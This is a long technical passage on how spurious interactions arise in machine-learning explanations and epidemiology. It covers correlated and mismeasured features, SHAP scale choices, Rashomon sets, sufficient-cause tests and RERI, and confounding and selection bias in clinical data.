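In *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, Matuschek and Kliegl (2015) found the same false interaction with features that were not normally distributed. It remained when they split each feature into a high and a low half, so recording blood tests as "normal" or "abnormal" does not protect against it.

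They also reanalysed a survey of 7,748 young people to see how the years of education these young people expected to complete depended on their parents' education. Mothers' and fathers' education were correlated at 0.67. When the model used a straight-line effect for each parent, the product of the two had a clearly positive coefficient (0.017, almost 12 standard errors from zero), which suggests that two educated parents raise expectations by more than the sum of their separate effects. When the model included a squared term for each parent, the coefficient became negative (−0.012, nearly 4 standard errors from zero), which an earlier researcher had taken as the true result. When the model used fully flexible curves for each parent, the interaction disappeared.

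According to *Interacting With Curves*, the false-positive rate of the usual regression test for interactions can reach 100% in realistic situations. Adding squared terms solves the problem in the derivation above, but Matuschek and Kliegl show that it can fail when the two features have a curved relationship. They conclude that statistics alone cannot always separate a curve from an interaction, and that researchers may need an experiment that makes the features independent.

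### Why flexible models are not immune

Boosted trees can learn a curve for x₁, but this removes the need for a false product only if they have enough data to learn the curve fully and the records measure x₁ accurately.

Gao and Sun show that a model can use false interactions to fit the part of a single feature's curve that is left over. They used FAST, the ranking method for GA2Ms, on simulated data with three real interactions, and chose how many pairs to keep by the error on held-out records. The procedure kept 20 pairs, the maximum, in every run. In 83% of the false pairs, one feature had an effect of its own, and the pair's surface helped to fit the rest of that feature's curve. Those surfaces improved the predictions on held-out records. A pair can therefore improve prediction, and so support the predictive claim, even when the outcome contains no such interaction.

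Measurement error creates a problem that no amount of data can solve. Suppose that risk rises with the square of a patient's true level of inflammation, T. The records contain two imperfect markers of it, such as white-cell count and C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that rises with inflammation from many causes. On a suitable scale, write the markers as w₁ = T + e₁ and w₂ = T + e₂, where T, e₁ and e₂ are independent and standard normal. The best estimate of T from both markers is (w₁ + w₂)/3, and the variance that remains around it is 1/3. The best possible prediction of T² is therefore

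E[T² | w₁, w₂] = (w₁ + w₂)²/9 + 1/3 = (w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂)/9 + 1/3.

The interaction term 2w₁w₂/9 would appear in a perfectly flexible model trained on unlimited patients, and again in every replication, although only one biological quantity, T, affects the risk. If w₁ measured T without error, the best prediction would be w₁², and w₂ would add nothing. Because w₁ does contain error, w₂ carries further information about T, and because the effect of T is curved, some of that information enters the prediction through the product w₁w₂. An interaction between two blood tests can therefore be a stable feature of the patient population and still reflect a single process.

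Gao and Sun simulated a related case. The outcome contained one interaction between two features, and the data also included a noisy copy of each feature, correlated at 0.9 with the original. In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies. The false pairs were about a seventh as strong as the true one, but they replicated, so the test could not reject them. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

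### How well the methods recover known interactions

On simulated data, researchers can compare a method's output with the formula that produced the outcomes. Gao and Sun did this for twelve formulas, counting how many of the true pairs each method placed among its top 15. In the same XGBoost models, TreeSHAP found 87% of the true pairs and H² found 48%. H² divides the size of an interaction by the two features' joint effect, so it can rank slight noise highly, and strong separate effects lower the score of a true interaction. Of the false pairs in H²'s top 15, 88% joined two irrelevant features. When Gao and Sun removed the division, the share of true pairs it found rose from 48% to 88%.

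TreeSHAP did much worse when the task was to find the interactions relevant to one individual. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, simulated outcomes from rules such as "add 1 if both features are below a threshold", with thresholds chosen so that each rule applied to about half of the individuals. They compared TreeSHAP with their own method, LocalLSSFind, which looks for features that often occur together on the paths an individual follows through a random forest. Lou and colleagues had found that such counts were a poor guide to interactions, but LocalLSSFind ignores splits that barely reduce the error. It also records each feature's sign, meaning whether a high or a low value matters. LocalLSSFind usually ranked the rules that applied to an individual near the top. TreeSHAP did not, even though Vuk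 and colleagues didn't require it to identify the signs.

The SHAP formula explains much of this failure. If a two-feature rule applies to half of the individuals, each condition must hold for about 71% of all individuals. The difference of differences in the SHAP calculation is then 0.09 for someone who meets both conditions, −0.21 for someone who meets one, and 0.50 for someone who meets neither. The interaction is weakest for the people the rule applies to, because SHAP replaces a removed feature with other people's values, and about 71% of people already meet each condition. TreeSHAP can describe the model correctly and still give the wrong answer to the question Vuk and colleagues asked.

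The comparison also favoured LocalLSSFind, since the simulated outcomes followed the kind of rule it assumes. The proof that it recovers the right interactions requires independent features, and Vuk and colleagues expect it to perform worse as correlations increase. Its success in this simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a panel of blood tests.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

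The derivation with x₁² shows how two different models can fit the same patients almost equally well. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, a model with only the product x₁x₂ captures about 90% of the variance of x₁². If x₁² accounts for 5% of the variation in an outcome, the correct model explains 5% and the product model explains 4.5%, a difference that many datasets are too small to detect.

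The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If F is the type of model, L the prediction error, f* the best model and ε a small tolerance, the set is

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to sets of models with nearly equal accuracy, and researchers have since shown how much explanations can vary within a set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares ten such models. The same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

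*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four kinds of tree model with logistic regression on 24 datasets. It used only cases where all five models predicted the same class, and measured how closely their SHAP values agreed on the ranking of features. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

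Some of that gap may have other causes, since logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree models and the study used a different SHAP algorithm for it. Thackshanaramana also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed produces the same model. These results concern single features. For interactions, the disagreement can be complete, because a logistic regression without product terms has no interactions in log-odds, whatever interactions the tree models have learned.

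Researchers can measure an interaction in every model in the set of accurate models and report the range. If even the lowest value is well above zero, every accurate model of that type uses the interaction. If the range includes zero, the data do not require it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes several ways of reporting such ranges for single features. This is most convincing when researchers can list the whole set, which *VAR* (2025) notes has recently become possible for decision trees and for models made of single-feature curves. *Can we Agree?* (2023) warns that the set is generally too hard to compute, so researchers have to sample from it. A range from a sample may be too narrow, because the sample can miss an accurate model that lacks the interaction.

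*Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) defines an interaction score as the rise in a model's error when an analyst scrambles two features, minus the rises from scrambling each one alone. The score recovers the known interactions in the quadratic formula, but correlation between features can distort it. For example, if the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, scrambling either feature raises a perfect model's mean squared error by 2, and scrambling both independently raises it by 4 + 2ρ. The score is then 2ρ, although the model contains no interaction. A range of such scores could therefore exclude zero just because the features are correlated.

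### Checking a reported interaction

The simplest check is to repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of model settings and the ranking of pairs, on resampled patients. Researchers can then report how often the pair appears and how much the size and sign of its interaction vary. Resampled datasets share many patients, which makes the results look more stable than they are. Using separate groups of patients gives a fairer comparison but leaves fewer patients for each model.

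Adding random features to the data shows how large an interaction can become by chance. In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) added four random features to data from HELIUS, a Dutch cohort of 21,570 people. Using RuleSHAP, their method for computing uncertainty intervals for SHAP values, they found no significant effect for any of the random features but a clear interaction between age and sex in predicting cholesterol.

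Researchers should also fit several types of model. A regression with a flexible curve for each feature plus the interaction in question can show whether the interaction remains after accounting for each feature's separate effect. A neural network is also a useful comparison because it may treat correlated copies of a feature differently from trees. If an interaction appears only in boosted trees, it may come from the way trees divide correlated features.

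The last check is a formal test of the interaction on patients whose data were not used to find it. Spadaccini and colleagues warn that choosing features with a machine-learning model and then testing them on the same data makes the results look too certain. The analyst should specify the pair of features and the direction and form of their interaction before the test, and correct for the number of pairs tested.

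A p-value calculated from a model's own outputs cannot replace this test. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) tested for interactions in an XGBoost model of electricity use and obtained approximate p-values as small as 10⁻²⁵⁰. They treat these values only as a rough guide, partly because a model's outputs contain no random noise. Such a p-value can show that the model contains an interaction, but the model may have learned that interaction from noise in its training data.

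Passing a test on held-out patients rules out most interactions learned from noise, but not those that come from measurement error or a hidden cause, because both usually affect the held-out patients as well as the training patients.

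## How the choice of scale creates or removes an interaction

Even an interaction that reappears in new patients can vanish when an analyst compares the same risks in a different unit. Take a disease and two exposures, A and B, with these invented risks:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 2% | 10% |
| A present | 4% | 20% |

We assume for now that these are the risks that would result from setting A and B to each combination, so they aren't affected by noise or confounding.

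### One table on three scales

On the additive scale, which compares risks by subtraction, A adds 2 percentage points to the risk when B is absent and 10 when B is present, so the interaction is 8 points (20 − 4 − 10 + 2). On the ratio scale, which compares risks by division, A doubles the risk with or without B, so there is no interaction. On the odds scale, where odds are p/(1 − p), A multiplies the odds by 2.04 when B is absent and by 2.25 when B is present. The interaction in log-odds is 0.10, which is small compared with the effect of A alone (0.71) or B alone (1.69).

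An interaction can be positive on one scale and negative on another. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.50% for both. The additive interaction is positive, at 2.99 percentage points. But the odds ratio for both exposures is 0.80 times the product of the two separate odds ratios, so the interaction in log-odds is negative.

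Two exposures that both affect a disease must interact on at least one of these scales. Write p₁₀ for the risk with A alone, p₀₁ for B alone, p₁₁ for both and p₀₀ for neither. If there is no additive interaction, then p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and it follows that

p₁₀p₀₁ − p₁₁p₀₀ = (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀).

The left side is zero only if there is no interaction on the ratio scale. The right side is the product of the two separate effects, so it is zero only if one exposure has no effect on its own. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is of little interest, because it means only that both exposures have some effect.

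A few interactions appear on every scale. If A raises the risk in people without B and lowers it in people with B, no change of scale can make the two effects equal. The same is true if A has an effect in one group and none in the other, as seems to be the case for some genetic variants that affect lung cancer only in smokers. But an interaction that appears on every scale may still not be causal. Among small babies, for example, the association between maternal smoking and death is reversed, and this reversal also appears on every scale.

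### What the software's default decides

By default, SHAP explains a tree model's raw output. For XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers this is in log-odds, while for random forest classifiers in scikit-learn, another common library, it is a probability. Suppose that an XGBoost model and a random forest have both learned the table exactly, and that A and B are independent and each present in half of patients. For a patient with both exposures, marginal averaging divides the gap between that patient's prediction and the average prediction as follows:

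| Unit | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.381 | 0.872 | 0.024 | 1.277 |
| Percentage points | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |

The interaction accounts for 2% of the gap when measured in log-odds and 18% when measured in probability. A researcher might ignore an interaction of 2% but build a hypothesis on one of 18%, even though the two models predict the same risk for every patient.

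A model with no interaction in log-odds can still have a large one in probability. If A multiplied the odds by 2.04 whether or not B was present, the risk with both exposures would be 18.5%, and the additive interaction would be 6.5 points. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives a general version of this result for models that are a weighted sum of features in log-odds. In these models, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature when computed in log-odds, but on all the features and how widely they vary when computed in probability.

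The choice of scale matters because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is S-shaped. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 10% risk to 15.5%, but a 50% risk to 62%. On the probability scale, a strong risk factor therefore seems to amplify the effect of every other feature, as long as the risks stay below about 50%.

*Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* reports a direct test for interactions in a model of hypertension, using Chilean survey data. The researchers compared XGBoost with a version whose trees split only once, which prevents interactions in log-odds. On held-out patients, the full model had an AUC of 0.8898 and the restricted one 0.8888. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it.) This is good evidence that interactions in log-odds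 add little to the ranking of patients. But in probability, even the restricted model has interactions between the features it uses. AUC can't be used to decide which scale is better, because converting log-odds to probabilities doesn't change the ranking.

Some clinical studies report SHAP values in log-odds and others in probabilities. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, about kidney injury in sepsis, uses log-odds because that was the model's output. *Radiomics-based explainable artificial intelligence to predict treatment response* converts the values to probabilities because log-odds are hard to interpret, but this conversion can also change which features appear to interact. Sometimes researchers can't choose the scale because of the software they use. For example, Seldon's *TreeSHAP* calculates interaction values only with the path-dependent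 algorithm, which can explain only the raw output.

Calibration, a final step that adjusts predicted risks to match observed ones, can also remove an interaction. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* calculated SHAP values from the model's output before this step. Suppose an uncalibrated model predicts the four risks in the table, but only 12% of patients with both exposures fall ill. Calibration would lower the 20% to 12%, and the additive interaction would disappear (12 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 0).

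### Which scale to use for decisions

The additive scale is the most useful for deciding whom to treat. In the invented table, removing A from 100 people who have B would prevent 10 cases, while removing it from 100 people without B would prevent 2. The risk ratios are equal, so they don't show this difference. In the lung cancer data, the risk ratios are misleading. Asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 in non-smokers and 4.7 in smokers, but removing it from smokers' homes would prevent about six times as many cancers per person as removing it from non-smokers' homes.

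Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions. However, VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% assessed an interaction but only one study reported an additive measure. They think the likely reason is convenience, because standard logistic regression software automatically reports the interaction in log-odds.

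### The dispute over biological readings

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman went further and argued that researchers should assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity. On this view, the 8 extra points in the table would be a sign that A and B work together in causing the disease. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* describes the usual practice of inferring synergism when Rothman's synergy index exceeds 1. The index divides the excess risk from both exposures together by the sum of the excess risks from each alone. For this table, it is (20 − 2)/(2 + 8) = 1.8.

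According to *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics*, a lively debate began in the early 1980s because researchers were widely overinterpreting interactions in logistic regression. VanderWeele and Knol trace the example of a disease that requires two independent steps to Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981). Suppose that the first step has a 20% chance, which exposure A raises to 40%, and the second has a 10% chance, which exposure B raises to 50%. Neither exposure affects the other's step. Multiplying the chances of the two steps gives the risks in this section's table: 2% with neither exposure, 4% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 20% with both.

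A very different biological mechanism could produce the same risks. Suppose that 2% of people fall ill regardless of exposure, another 2% fall ill if exposed to A, and another 8% if exposed to B. A further 8% fall ill only if exposed to both, because A and B react in the body to form a poison. The risks are again 2% with neither exposure, 4% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 20% with both. Comparing these risks could not distinguish the poison from the two independent steps, even in a huge trial that randomised both exposures.

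Thompson (1991) suggested some rules of thumb. If two exposures act on separate steps of a disease without interacting biologically, their risk ratios should multiply. If a single harmful event is enough to cause the disease, their risk differences should add. VanderWeele and Knol warn against using these rules to infer the mechanism from the risks, because additive risks could also come from a two-step disease in which the exposures work against each other. Thompson concluded that choosing between theories of how a disease develops "is enhanced hardly at all by the epidemiological assessment of interaction", as quoted in *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics*. The explanatory paper for the 2007 guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* also states that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological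 mechanism.

Some evidence suggests that effects tend to multiply, which would make an interaction on the ratio scale more noteworthy. In 125 meta-analyses cited by VanderWeele and Knol, effects varied detectably between studies in 47% when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. But the gap may arise only because the statistical test detects variation more easily on one scale than on the other.

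### People who need both exposures

Researchers can sometimes learn more from the four risks by asking how individuals would respond to each combination of exposures. This approach starts from Rothman's sufficient-cause model, in which a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together bring about the disease (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012, *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*). Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie, with one slice for each condition. A disease can have many sufficient causes, and two exposures interact in Rothman's sense if they are both part of the same one.

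*Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine possible classes of sufficient cause for two yes-or-no exposures. One class involves neither exposure, four involve the presence or absence of a single exposure, and four involve a combination. A study supplies only four risks, which is too few to work out the contributions of all nine classes.

Even complete knowledge of how a person would respond to each combination of exposures may not identify their sufficient causes, the sets of conditions that together produce disease. Someone who would fall ill with A, with B or with both, but not with neither, might have one sufficient cause containing A and another containing B. Three sufficient causes would fit equally well: A with B, A without B, and B without A. A sufficient cause containing both A and B is certain only if the person would fall ill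 with both exposures but not with either alone. This pattern is called a sufficient-cause interaction.

Earlier tests for it assumed that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, removed that assumption. Their condition is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0.

Counting people shows why this works. In the table, 20% of people would fall ill if exposed to both A and B. At most 4% of all people would also fall ill with A alone, and at most 10% with B alone. That leaves at least 6% (0.20 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.06) who would fall ill with both exposures but not with either one alone.

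Some of this 6% might also fall ill with neither exposure, if each exposure alone protected them. At most 2% of people fall ill with neither, so at least 4% would fall ill only with both exposures. VanderWeele and Knol call this stronger pattern an epistatic interaction.

If neither exposure ever prevents the disease in anyone, a weaker condition is enough, and any positive additive interaction shows that some people need both exposures to fall ill. The 2% who would fall ill with neither exposure would also fall ill with A alone and with B alone, so the calculation has subtracted them twice. Adding them back once gives 8%, which is the additive interaction. Subject knowledge has to support the assumption that neither exposure is ever preventive. VanderWeele and Knol consider it plausible for smoking and lung cancer but not for alcohol and stroke, since alcohol may protect some people.

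### Relative excess risk due to interaction

Many studies report only ratios. Analysts can then use the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, which is the additive interaction divided by the baseline risk. With RR for the risk ratio relative to people with neither exposure,

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1.

For the table this is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4. VanderWeele and Knol give the values it must exceed:

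| Assumption | To show that some people fall ill with both exposures but not with one | To show that some people fall ill only with both |
|---|---|---|
| None about prevention | 1 | 2 |
| At least one exposure never prevents the disease | 1 | 1 |
| Neither exposure ever prevents the disease | 0 | 0 |

The whole confidence interval for RERI should lie above the threshold. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study of diarrhoea in which the risk ratio was 2.63 for rotavirus alone, 1.13 for the parasite *Giardia* alone and 10.72 for both. RERI was 7.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.13 to 18.92, which lies entirely above even the strictest threshold.

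A larger RERI does not always mean a larger additive interaction. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the additive interaction is 2 percentage points in both men and women, but RERI is 1 in men and 2 in women because the women's baseline risk is half as high. Odds ratios can replace risk ratios in the RERI formula only when the outcome is rare enough (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023). In this section's table, the risk reaches 20%, and using odds ratios would give a RERI of 5.8 instead of 4.

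The sign of an interaction in a SHAP plot is a poor substitute for these tests. The lung cancer data pass the test even without assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, because the risk with both exposures exceeds the sum of the risks with each alone by 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88 percentage points. Yet a log-odds plot of a model that had learned the same risks would show smoking and asbestos weakening each other's effects. A researcher who dismissed the interaction because of that plot would miss evidence that some people developed cancer only because they had both exposures.

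That conclusion requires the effects of both exposures to be unconfounded. Hidden causes, patient selection and treatment can all violate this assumption. A failed test is also inconclusive, because the conditions VanderWeele and Robins give in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* (2006) are sufficient but not necessary. The calculation subtracts everyone who would fall ill with A alone and everyone who would fall ill with B alone, so it subtracts people in both groups twice. If there are many of them, the result can be negative even though other people fall ill only if they have both exposures.

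### What "mechanism" leaves unsaid

Both biological stories behind the table pass the test. In the poison story, 8% of people need both exposures by construction. In the two-step story, A is necessary for the first step in 20% of people and B is necessary for the second in 40%. Since the steps are independent, both are necessary in 8% (0.20 × 0.40). The test correctly shows that such people exist in both stories, but a drug that stopped A and B from reacting would help only in the poison story.

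VanderWeele and Knol describe a genetic example in which one variant stops the body from producing one protein, another variant stops it from producing a second, and disease occurs only if both proteins are missing. The variants belong to the same sufficient cause, or "pie", but the proteins cannot react with each other because neither is present. For this reason VanderWeele and Knol prefer the term "mechanistic interaction" to "biologic interaction", and would accept "sufficient cause interaction" if even "mechanistic" is too strong.

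### Why laboratory values complicate the test

The test requires each exposure to be either present or absent. Blood tests give a range of values, so the analyst must choose two values of each to compare, and the additive interaction can change sign depending on that choice. Suppose a one-step rise in either of two blood tests triples the odds of disease, with no interaction in log-odds. If the starting risk is 2%, the risk is 5.8% after one rise and 15.5% after both, and the additive interaction is about +6 percentage points. If the starting values are higher and the starting risk is 50%, the risks are 75% and 90%, and the interaction is −10 points. The test cannot succeed at this higher starting risk, because the 75% risks from each rise alone add up to more than 100%.

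Evidence for an interaction can depend on the cut-off between "normal" and "high" as well as on the scale. *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes* examined uric acid and lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, in patients with a completely blocked coronary artery. When the researchers set the threshold for high lipoprotein(a) at 300 mg/L, three additive measures, including RERI, supported an interaction. At 500 mg/L, only one of the three remained statistically significant. The main analysis showed no significant interaction on the ratio scale. The researchers interpret the result as excess joint risk in their patients and do not claim that it proves a biological interaction.

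Cut-offs can also create an interaction with a test that has no effect. Suppose that each unit of test A adds 2 percentage points to the risk and test B adds nothing, but the two tests tend to rise together. Average A might be 1 unit when both tests are low, 2 when only B is high, 4 when only A is high, and 7 when both are high. The risks are then 2%, 4%, 8% and 14%. The risk when both are high exceeds the sum of the risks when only one is high (14 − 8 − 4 = 2), so the table passes the test for interaction even though only A affects the risk. This happens because the cut-off treats everyone with high A as having the same exposure, although those who also have high B have a higher average A.

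A similar problem arises if two features measure the same thing. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, discuss a "sham combination", in which the two exposures are doses of one substance. Suppose the risk is 1% with no dose, 2% with one and 6% with two. The calculation gives 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 points, so some people need both doses, but the substance is interacting only with itself. Under the epidemiological definition, such a combination counts as non-interacting only if risk rises in a straight line with dose. Toxicologists instead compare the joint effect with the effect they would expect, using one model for substances that act alike and another for those that act differently. Two blood tests that both partly reflect inflammation may resemble two doses of the same substance more than two separate causes.

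Even a well-chosen cut-off does not justify assuming the weaker condition, that a high value never protects anyone. For tests such as potassium, where both low and high values are dangerous, raising the level could help one patient and harm another. The proof also relies on counting people who fall ill, so it does not apply when the outcome is a continuous measurement, such as the yearly loss of kidney function. VanderWeele and Knol doubt that the additive scale reveals anything about mechanism in that case.

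## How hidden causes, patient selection and treatment produce interactions

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have an undiagnosed illness. Half of them die, compared with 5% of the other patients. The hospital measures two blood markers, and each is high in 80% of patients with the illness and 20% of the rest. Within each group, the markers vary independently of each other. Neither marker affects survival.

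| | Patients per 1,000 | Of whom ill | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither marker high | 580 | 4 | 5.3% |
| Only the first high | 160 | 16 | 9.5% |
| Only the second high | 160 | 16 | 9.5% |
| Both high | 100 | 64 | 33.8% |

The additive interaction is 20.1 percentage points (33.8 − 9.5 − 9.5 + 5.3). The markers also interact on the log-odds scale. Each marker alone multiplies the odds of death by 1.87, so without an interaction the two together would multiply them by 3.5, but they multiply them by 9.1. The table also passes the strictest test for a mechanistic interaction, because 33.8 − 9.5 − 9.5 − 5.3 is greater than zero. That test assumes no confounding. An analyst who forgot this would conclude that at least 9.5% of patients die only if both markers are high, when the true figure is zero and a drug that lowered both markers would prevent no deaths.

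The interaction arises from how the two markers combine as evidence of illness. A high marker multiplies the odds of illness by 4 (80% divided by 20%), and a low one divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability of illness is 0.7% with neither marker high, 10% with one and 64% with both. One high result could easily be chance, but two are hard to explain without the illness. The risk of death is 5% plus 45% of the probability of illness, so it also rises more with the second high marker than with the first.

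If the illness were more common, the same markers would produce a different interaction:

| Patients with the illness | Neither high | One high | Both high | Additive interaction | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 33.8% | +20.1 points | +0.95 |
| 50% | 7.6% | 27.5% | 47.4% | 0 | −0.66 |
| 90% | 21.2% | 45.5% | 49.7% | −20.1 points | −0.96 |

When most patients have the illness, one high blood marker makes it nearly certain, so a second adds little. Researchers in a general ward and an intensive care unit could therefore report opposite interactions between the same two markers, and each result would replicate in new patients from the same unit.

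Recording the illness would remove the interaction, because the risk is 50% for everyone who has it and 5% for everyone who does not, regardless of their markers. Recording it imperfectly would be much less effective. If the model included a third marker, as accurate as the other two, the additive interaction between the first two would still be 13 points in patients whose third marker was high and 11 points in the rest. A model with hundreds of features may therefore still lack the one that would remove an interaction.

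### Patients selected by their illnesses

Carriero and colleagues combined a hidden cause with patient selection in their simulation of kidney disease. They trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions as features. On another 100,000 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the observed ones. Insulin contributed most to the predictions despite having no effect on the disease, and greater age lowered the predicted risk although it raised the actual risk. Smoking contributed least, despite being a cause, because it acted through hypertension, which the model already included.

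Carriero and colleagues' simulation examined the contributions of single features, not interactions. To see how selection affects interactions, suppose that 10% of people have kidney disease and that it is unrelated to hip fractures and pneumonia. A person with none of these conditions has a 2% chance of being in hospital, and each condition adds 20 percentage points.

| | In hospital, if they have kidney disease | In hospital, if they do not | Inpatients who have kidney disease |
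|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fracture nor pneumonia | 22% | 2% | 55% |
| One of the two | 42% | 22% | 17.5% |
| Both | 62% | 42% | 14.1% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Writing Y for kidney disease, A and B for the other two conditions and S for being in hospital,

odds(Y | A, B, S) = odds(Y | A, B) × P(S | A, B, Y) / P(S | A, B, not Y).

The first term on the right is always 1 to 9, so everything else in the column comes from selection. Among inpatients without pneumonia, a hip fracture appears to lower the risk of kidney disease from 55% to 17.5%. Among those with pneumonia, it appears to lower the risk only from 17.5% to 14.1%. This additive interaction of 34 points arises because many inpatients with neither condition were there because of kidney disease, which is also why age looked protective. A researcher who overlooked this might look for a way in which pneumonia blocks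 a protective response to fractures.

Selection doesn't always have this effect. If each condition tripled the chance of being in hospital, regardless of the person's other conditions, the ratio in the formula would be 3 for every combination of A and B. Kidney disease would then affect 25% of inpatients in every row, so there would be no association or interaction. The amount of bias therefore depends on how the reasons for admission combine, which clinical databases don't usually record.

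How large such biases are in practice is disputed. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, explain that they can match ordinary confounding when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect selection, as in the kidney example. Many prediction models instead concern something that happens after admission, such as death. A later death cannot have caused the admission, so the bias has to come from a hidden factor that affects both, and it tends to be smaller. Banack and colleagues give a formula for its upper limit. If the hidden factor multiplies both the chance of selection and the risk of the outcome by R, in exposed and unexposed people alike, the observed risk ratio can be too high by a factor of at most

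(R² / (2R − 1))².

This limit is 1.8 when R is 2 and 3.2 when R is 3. An interaction compares two such ratios, and the errors in those ratios may cancel or add up. Many real interactions are no larger than this limit, so even a moderate bias could explain them.

In the best-known interaction that researchers attribute to selection, mothers' smoking appears to protect small babies but harm larger ones. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the association changes direction at a birthweight of about 3,000 grams. Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and women with high blood pressure with those without it. It's unlikely that all these factors protect small or early babies, so a shared statistical cause is more plausible than a separate biological mechanism for each.

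But even here the explanation is not fully confirmed. Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, studied pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, in 203,990 births. Once they separated out the harm done by premature birth, pre-eclampsia appeared to reduce deaths, with a risk ratio of 0.60. The apparent protection remained after they adjusted for three other complications that could have created the bias: early separation of the placenta, poor growth and infection of the membranes. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain it only by strongly affecting mortality. Birth defects, which they mention as a candidate, might have a strong enough effect, but the records lacked them, so the study could not test this.

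### The Table 2 fallacy

Researchers often respond to confounding by including more variables in the model. This can work for one exposure chosen in advance, but the same model will usually be wrong for estimating the effects of the other variables. The second table of a medical paper usually lists every variable's adjusted association with the outcome, and readers then interpret each association as that variable's effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this mistake in *The Table 2 Fallacy*.

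Westreich and Greenland give the example of a study of whether HIV infection increases the risk of stroke. Smoking and age affect both, so the analyst adjusts for them, and the coefficient for HIV then represents its total effect. Because smoking raises the risk of HIV infection in this example and the model includes HIV, the smoking coefficient leaves out any harm that occurs through infection. Carriero and colleagues' model ranked smoking last for the same reason, since it included hypertension and so left out any harm from smoking that occurs through hypertension.

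Now suppose a hidden factor affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, since adjusting for smoking blocks the only route from the hidden factor to HIV. The smoking coefficient is confounded. The age coefficient also becomes biased, because age and the hidden factor both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider. The analyst can't fix this by dropping smoking from the model, because estimating the effect of HIV requires adjusting for it. *Generalized linear models for prognosis and intervention* gives the general rule that estimating the effect of a different exposure usually requires a different model.

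A hidden cause can produce a statistical interaction even when the main exposure is free of confounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HIV raises the risk of stroke by 5 percentage points in poor people and by 1 point in everyone else, whether or not they smoke. If 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers are poor, HIV raises the risk by 3.4 points in smokers (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and by 1.8 points in non-smokers (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). The difference of 1.6 points is real effect modification, and a model with an interaction term for HIV and smoking would estimate it correctly. Yet helping smokers to quit would not reduce the harm that HIV does to them, because quitting would not change whether they are poor. Westreich and Greenland point out that in such a case "interaction terms" may not represent any causal interaction.

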